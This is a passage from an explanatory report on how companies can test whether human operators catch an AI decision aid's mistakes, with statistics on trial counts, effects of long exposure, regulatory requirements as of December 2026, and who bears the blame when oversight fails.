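Testers can either script wrong advice or corrupt the AI's inputs so that it makes its own mistakes. Scripted errors are the same for every crew, which makes results easier to compare. Corrupted inputs produce more realistic errors, but the errors may differ between runs. A sensible compromise is to corrupt the inputs during development, collect the most convincing mistakes, and script those for the tests.

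An operator's response to the AI's first failure is the hardest to test because each operator can experience it only once. Someone who has just caught a planted error will be looking for another. The company could let the AI perform well through several months of ordinary simulator training and then inject a failure into a session that looks like the others. Operators should know this will happen at some point, but not when.

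### What to measure

The detection rate is the share of injected failures that operators recognise in time to prevent harm. Testers should report it together with the share of sound plans that operators reject, since a suspicious operator can raise both.

Time to correct action runs from when the evidence becomes available to when the operator takes a step that solves the problem. Pressing "take control" does not count as that step. If eight out of ten crews act after an average of six minutes and the other two never act, the six-minute average leaves out the two crews that matter most. It is better to report how many of the ten crews acted before the deadline.

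A time budget based on the slowest response in a test may still be too short. In 30 independent trials, there is a 21 percent chance that none of the responses comes from the slowest 5 percent of operators' possible responses. It takes 59 trials to reduce that chance below 5 percent.

To measure situation awareness, testers can freeze the simulator, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. "Which line is closest to its limit?" tests whether the operator knows what is happening. "May the AI switch without asking?" tests whether the operator understands the AI's mode, and "What will happen at 15:00 if nobody acts?" tests whether they can look ahead. Testers then check the answers against the simulator's record. The pauses interrupt the work and the questions hint at what to watch, so testers should leave them out of some runs.

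Testers usually measure workload by asking operators to rate it after a scenario. These ratings can miss a loss of attention, as they did with Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear crews, so testers should also record observable behavior, such as missed phone calls or the time operators spend searching through screens.

Ratings of trust and satisfaction can show what irritates operators and help predict whether they will use a tool, but they can't replace these measures. Suppose operators give display A a trust score of 85 and catch 30 percent of bad plans with it, but give display B a score of 60 and catch 70 percent. A company that compared only trust scores would choose the more dangerous display. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar conflict between people's ratings and their resistance to wrong advice.

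The company also has to set a pass mark. The NRC accepts several bases for setting one, including an engineering requirement and a comparison with an existing system. For the grid AI, the requirement might be that crews decide by 14:50. The comparison might be with the share of overloads that crews resolve safely without the AI. It makes sense to use both, because crews could meet every deadline and still do worse than they did without the AI.

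### How many trials are enough

Suppose 30 operators each face one injected failure and all of them catch it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that operators almost never miss such failures. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of p that solves

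(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 30 trials, the answer is 9.5 percent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials with no misses | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row gives the number of senior operators who use GridOptions at TenneT. With one miss in 30 trials, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 15 percent. To show a rate below 1 percent, a company would need about 470 trials with one miss, compared with 299 with none.

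Ten crews that each complete 30 trials also produce 300 results, but these aren't independent. A crew that checks the maintenance schedule in one trial will probably check it in the next. A common correction is

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per crew and r measures how similar one crew's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.3, the 300 trials count as 300 / 9.7, or about 31. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 9 percent, almost the same as for 30 operators tested once each. Adding trials with the same ten crews hardly helps, because at this value of r they can never count for more than 33.

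The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. If no crew misses a failure, the company can't estimate r from the results and has to assume a value or take it from other tests. The correction also ignores learning, which usually makes later trials easier. And 300 trials of one scenario provide little evidence about any other.

Few companies will be able to demonstrate a miss rate below 1 percent. A grid company with 40 operators could test each of them once on a first failure, and even if none of them missed it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7 percent. It is more realistic to design the system so that it stays safe if operators miss one bad plan in ten. For example, a separate automatic check that also misses one in ten would reduce the combined rate to 1 percent, if the operators and the check don't tend to miss the same plans.

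### Testing after long exposure

A test in the first week measures operators who are still getting to know the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 of the trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

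One proposal is to measure four effects. Suppose operators who have never used the AI resolve 70 percent of simulated overloads correctly, first-time users resolve 85 percent, and operators who have used it for six months resolve 75 percent. Suppose also that when the company switches the AI off for this last group, they resolve 60 percent.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in points |
|---|---|---|
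| Immediate | First use against no AI | 85 − 70 = +15 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 75 − 85 = −10 |
| Global | Long use against no AI | 75 − 70 = +5 |
| Skilling | AI removed after long use against no AI | 60 − 70 = −10 |

A company that tested only at the start would expect a benefit three times as large as the one that remained after six months, and wouldn't know that its operators had become worse at working alone. In the Polish colonoscopy study, researchers tried to measure a similar effect on skill, but without random assignment.

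To separate the four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign people to groups. One group always has the AI, another never does, and the rest either start using it or lose it at different times. Many existing trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the person gets help. This can bias the results, because everyone gets some experience with the AI, which may affect the decisions they make without it.

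The case for this design rests on mathematics and simulations. The design gives less precise estimates than simpler ones for some purposes, and it assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. A company with 12 operators couldn't fill all the groups, but it could test its operators at the start, after three months and after a year, using new scenarios of similar difficulty and switching the AI off in some of them.

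The NRC expects plants to track human performance, for example during simulator training, from the time they first load fuel, and to catch any decline before it compromises safety. It doesn't expect them to repeat the full validation at regular intervals, but a modification that changes operators' tasks or workload may need a new one. Because updates can also change where a learned model fails, the company should at least repeat the failure tests after each significant update.

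### What regulators require in December 2026

A rule can require a feature, such as a stop button, or it can require evidence that people can use the feature successfully. Most AI-specific rules require only the feature.

| Rules | Status | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | Mainly features |
| European aviation | Binding cockpit rules, with AI rules still in development | Evidence for cockpits, mainly features for AI so far |
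| US nuclear power | Binding regulations and non-binding guidance | Evidence from crews, through the guidance |
| US clinical decision support | Law and non-binding guidance | A feature for exempt software, evidence for many medical devices |

The AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The word "effectively" suggests that performance matters, but the article doesn't specify a test, a measure or a pass mark.

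The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, including safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

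The same regulation narrows what counts as a safety component. Under it, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, and systems meant only for user assistance, automation or performance optimisation don't perform a safety function. A supplier might therefore argue that Article 14 doesn't apply to its grid AI because it is an optimisation tool, even if a bad plan could black out a town.

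Technical standards could eventually define effective oversight more precisely. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

In aviation, the AI Act applies mostly through aviation legislation, which has to take the Act's requirements into account. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025. Its earlier guidance, as Stroeve and colleagues describe it, sets objectives for explanations, interfaces, teamwork between people and AI, and the management of errors and workload. These objectives mainly concern how the system is designed. Existing European cockpit rules go further by requiring manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the equipment.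 In the United States, the lawmakers who questioned the testing of SMART were asking the FAA for similar evidence.

US nuclear regulation comes closest to requiring proof of human performance. The binding rules require only that designs reflect state-of-the-art human-factors principles, but NRC staff use NUREG-0711 to judge whether a design complies. That document isn't law, but it calls for tests with real crews. It remains current, since the interface handbook that O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) revised still refers reviewers to it.

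New NRC rules for advanced reactors, finalised in 2026, let reviewers adjust the depth of their human-factors review. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that the depth depends partly on whether the plant can handle an accident by itself or needs its operators to act. This distinction is sensible for other industries too, because a company has less to prove about people if its safety case doesn't rely on them.

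In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let doctors independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The law requires this feature but doesn't require tests of whether doctors catch bad recommendations, and trials of AI-assisted diagnosis suggest that they often don't.

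Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. For devices whose misuse could cause serious harm, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing with at least 15 representative users from each user group. Such tests provide evidence of human performance, but 15 flawless trials are still compatible with a failure rate of 18 percent.

### Who takes the blame

Critics argue that human-oversight duties can protect companies more than the public. Saghafian and colleagues observe that the operator ends up responsible for the consequences while being less involved in the system and understanding less of what it does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

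Suppose a grid operator has 30 seconds to review each of 1,000 proposals a day and approves one that causes a blackout. The manual says to check every proposal carefully, and the log names the operator as the approver. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that how closely the overseer followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. Nobody could have checked every proposal carefully at that pace all day, but the log wouldn't record that.

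One reply is that the AI Act places its duties on companies. Providers must make effective oversight possible, and companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Abolishing the oversight duty would also remove a safeguard in cases where people do catch errors.

Relying on operator oversight makes sense only if someone checks that it is possible. Faas and colleagues summarise a proposal by Sterz and colleagues that overseers are effective only if they have power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own behaviour, and motivation to do the job properly. A simulator can test the first two directly. Testing on night shifts would help assess the third, since exhausted operators lack that control.

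If crews fail these tests under their normal workload, the company has given them a duty they can't meet and should change the system or the staffing. The results can also protect operators who pass. If good crews miss 20 percent of bad plans in the simulator, a miss at work is an expected result of the design and isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require companies to run such tests, so an operator who is blamed may have no results to cite.
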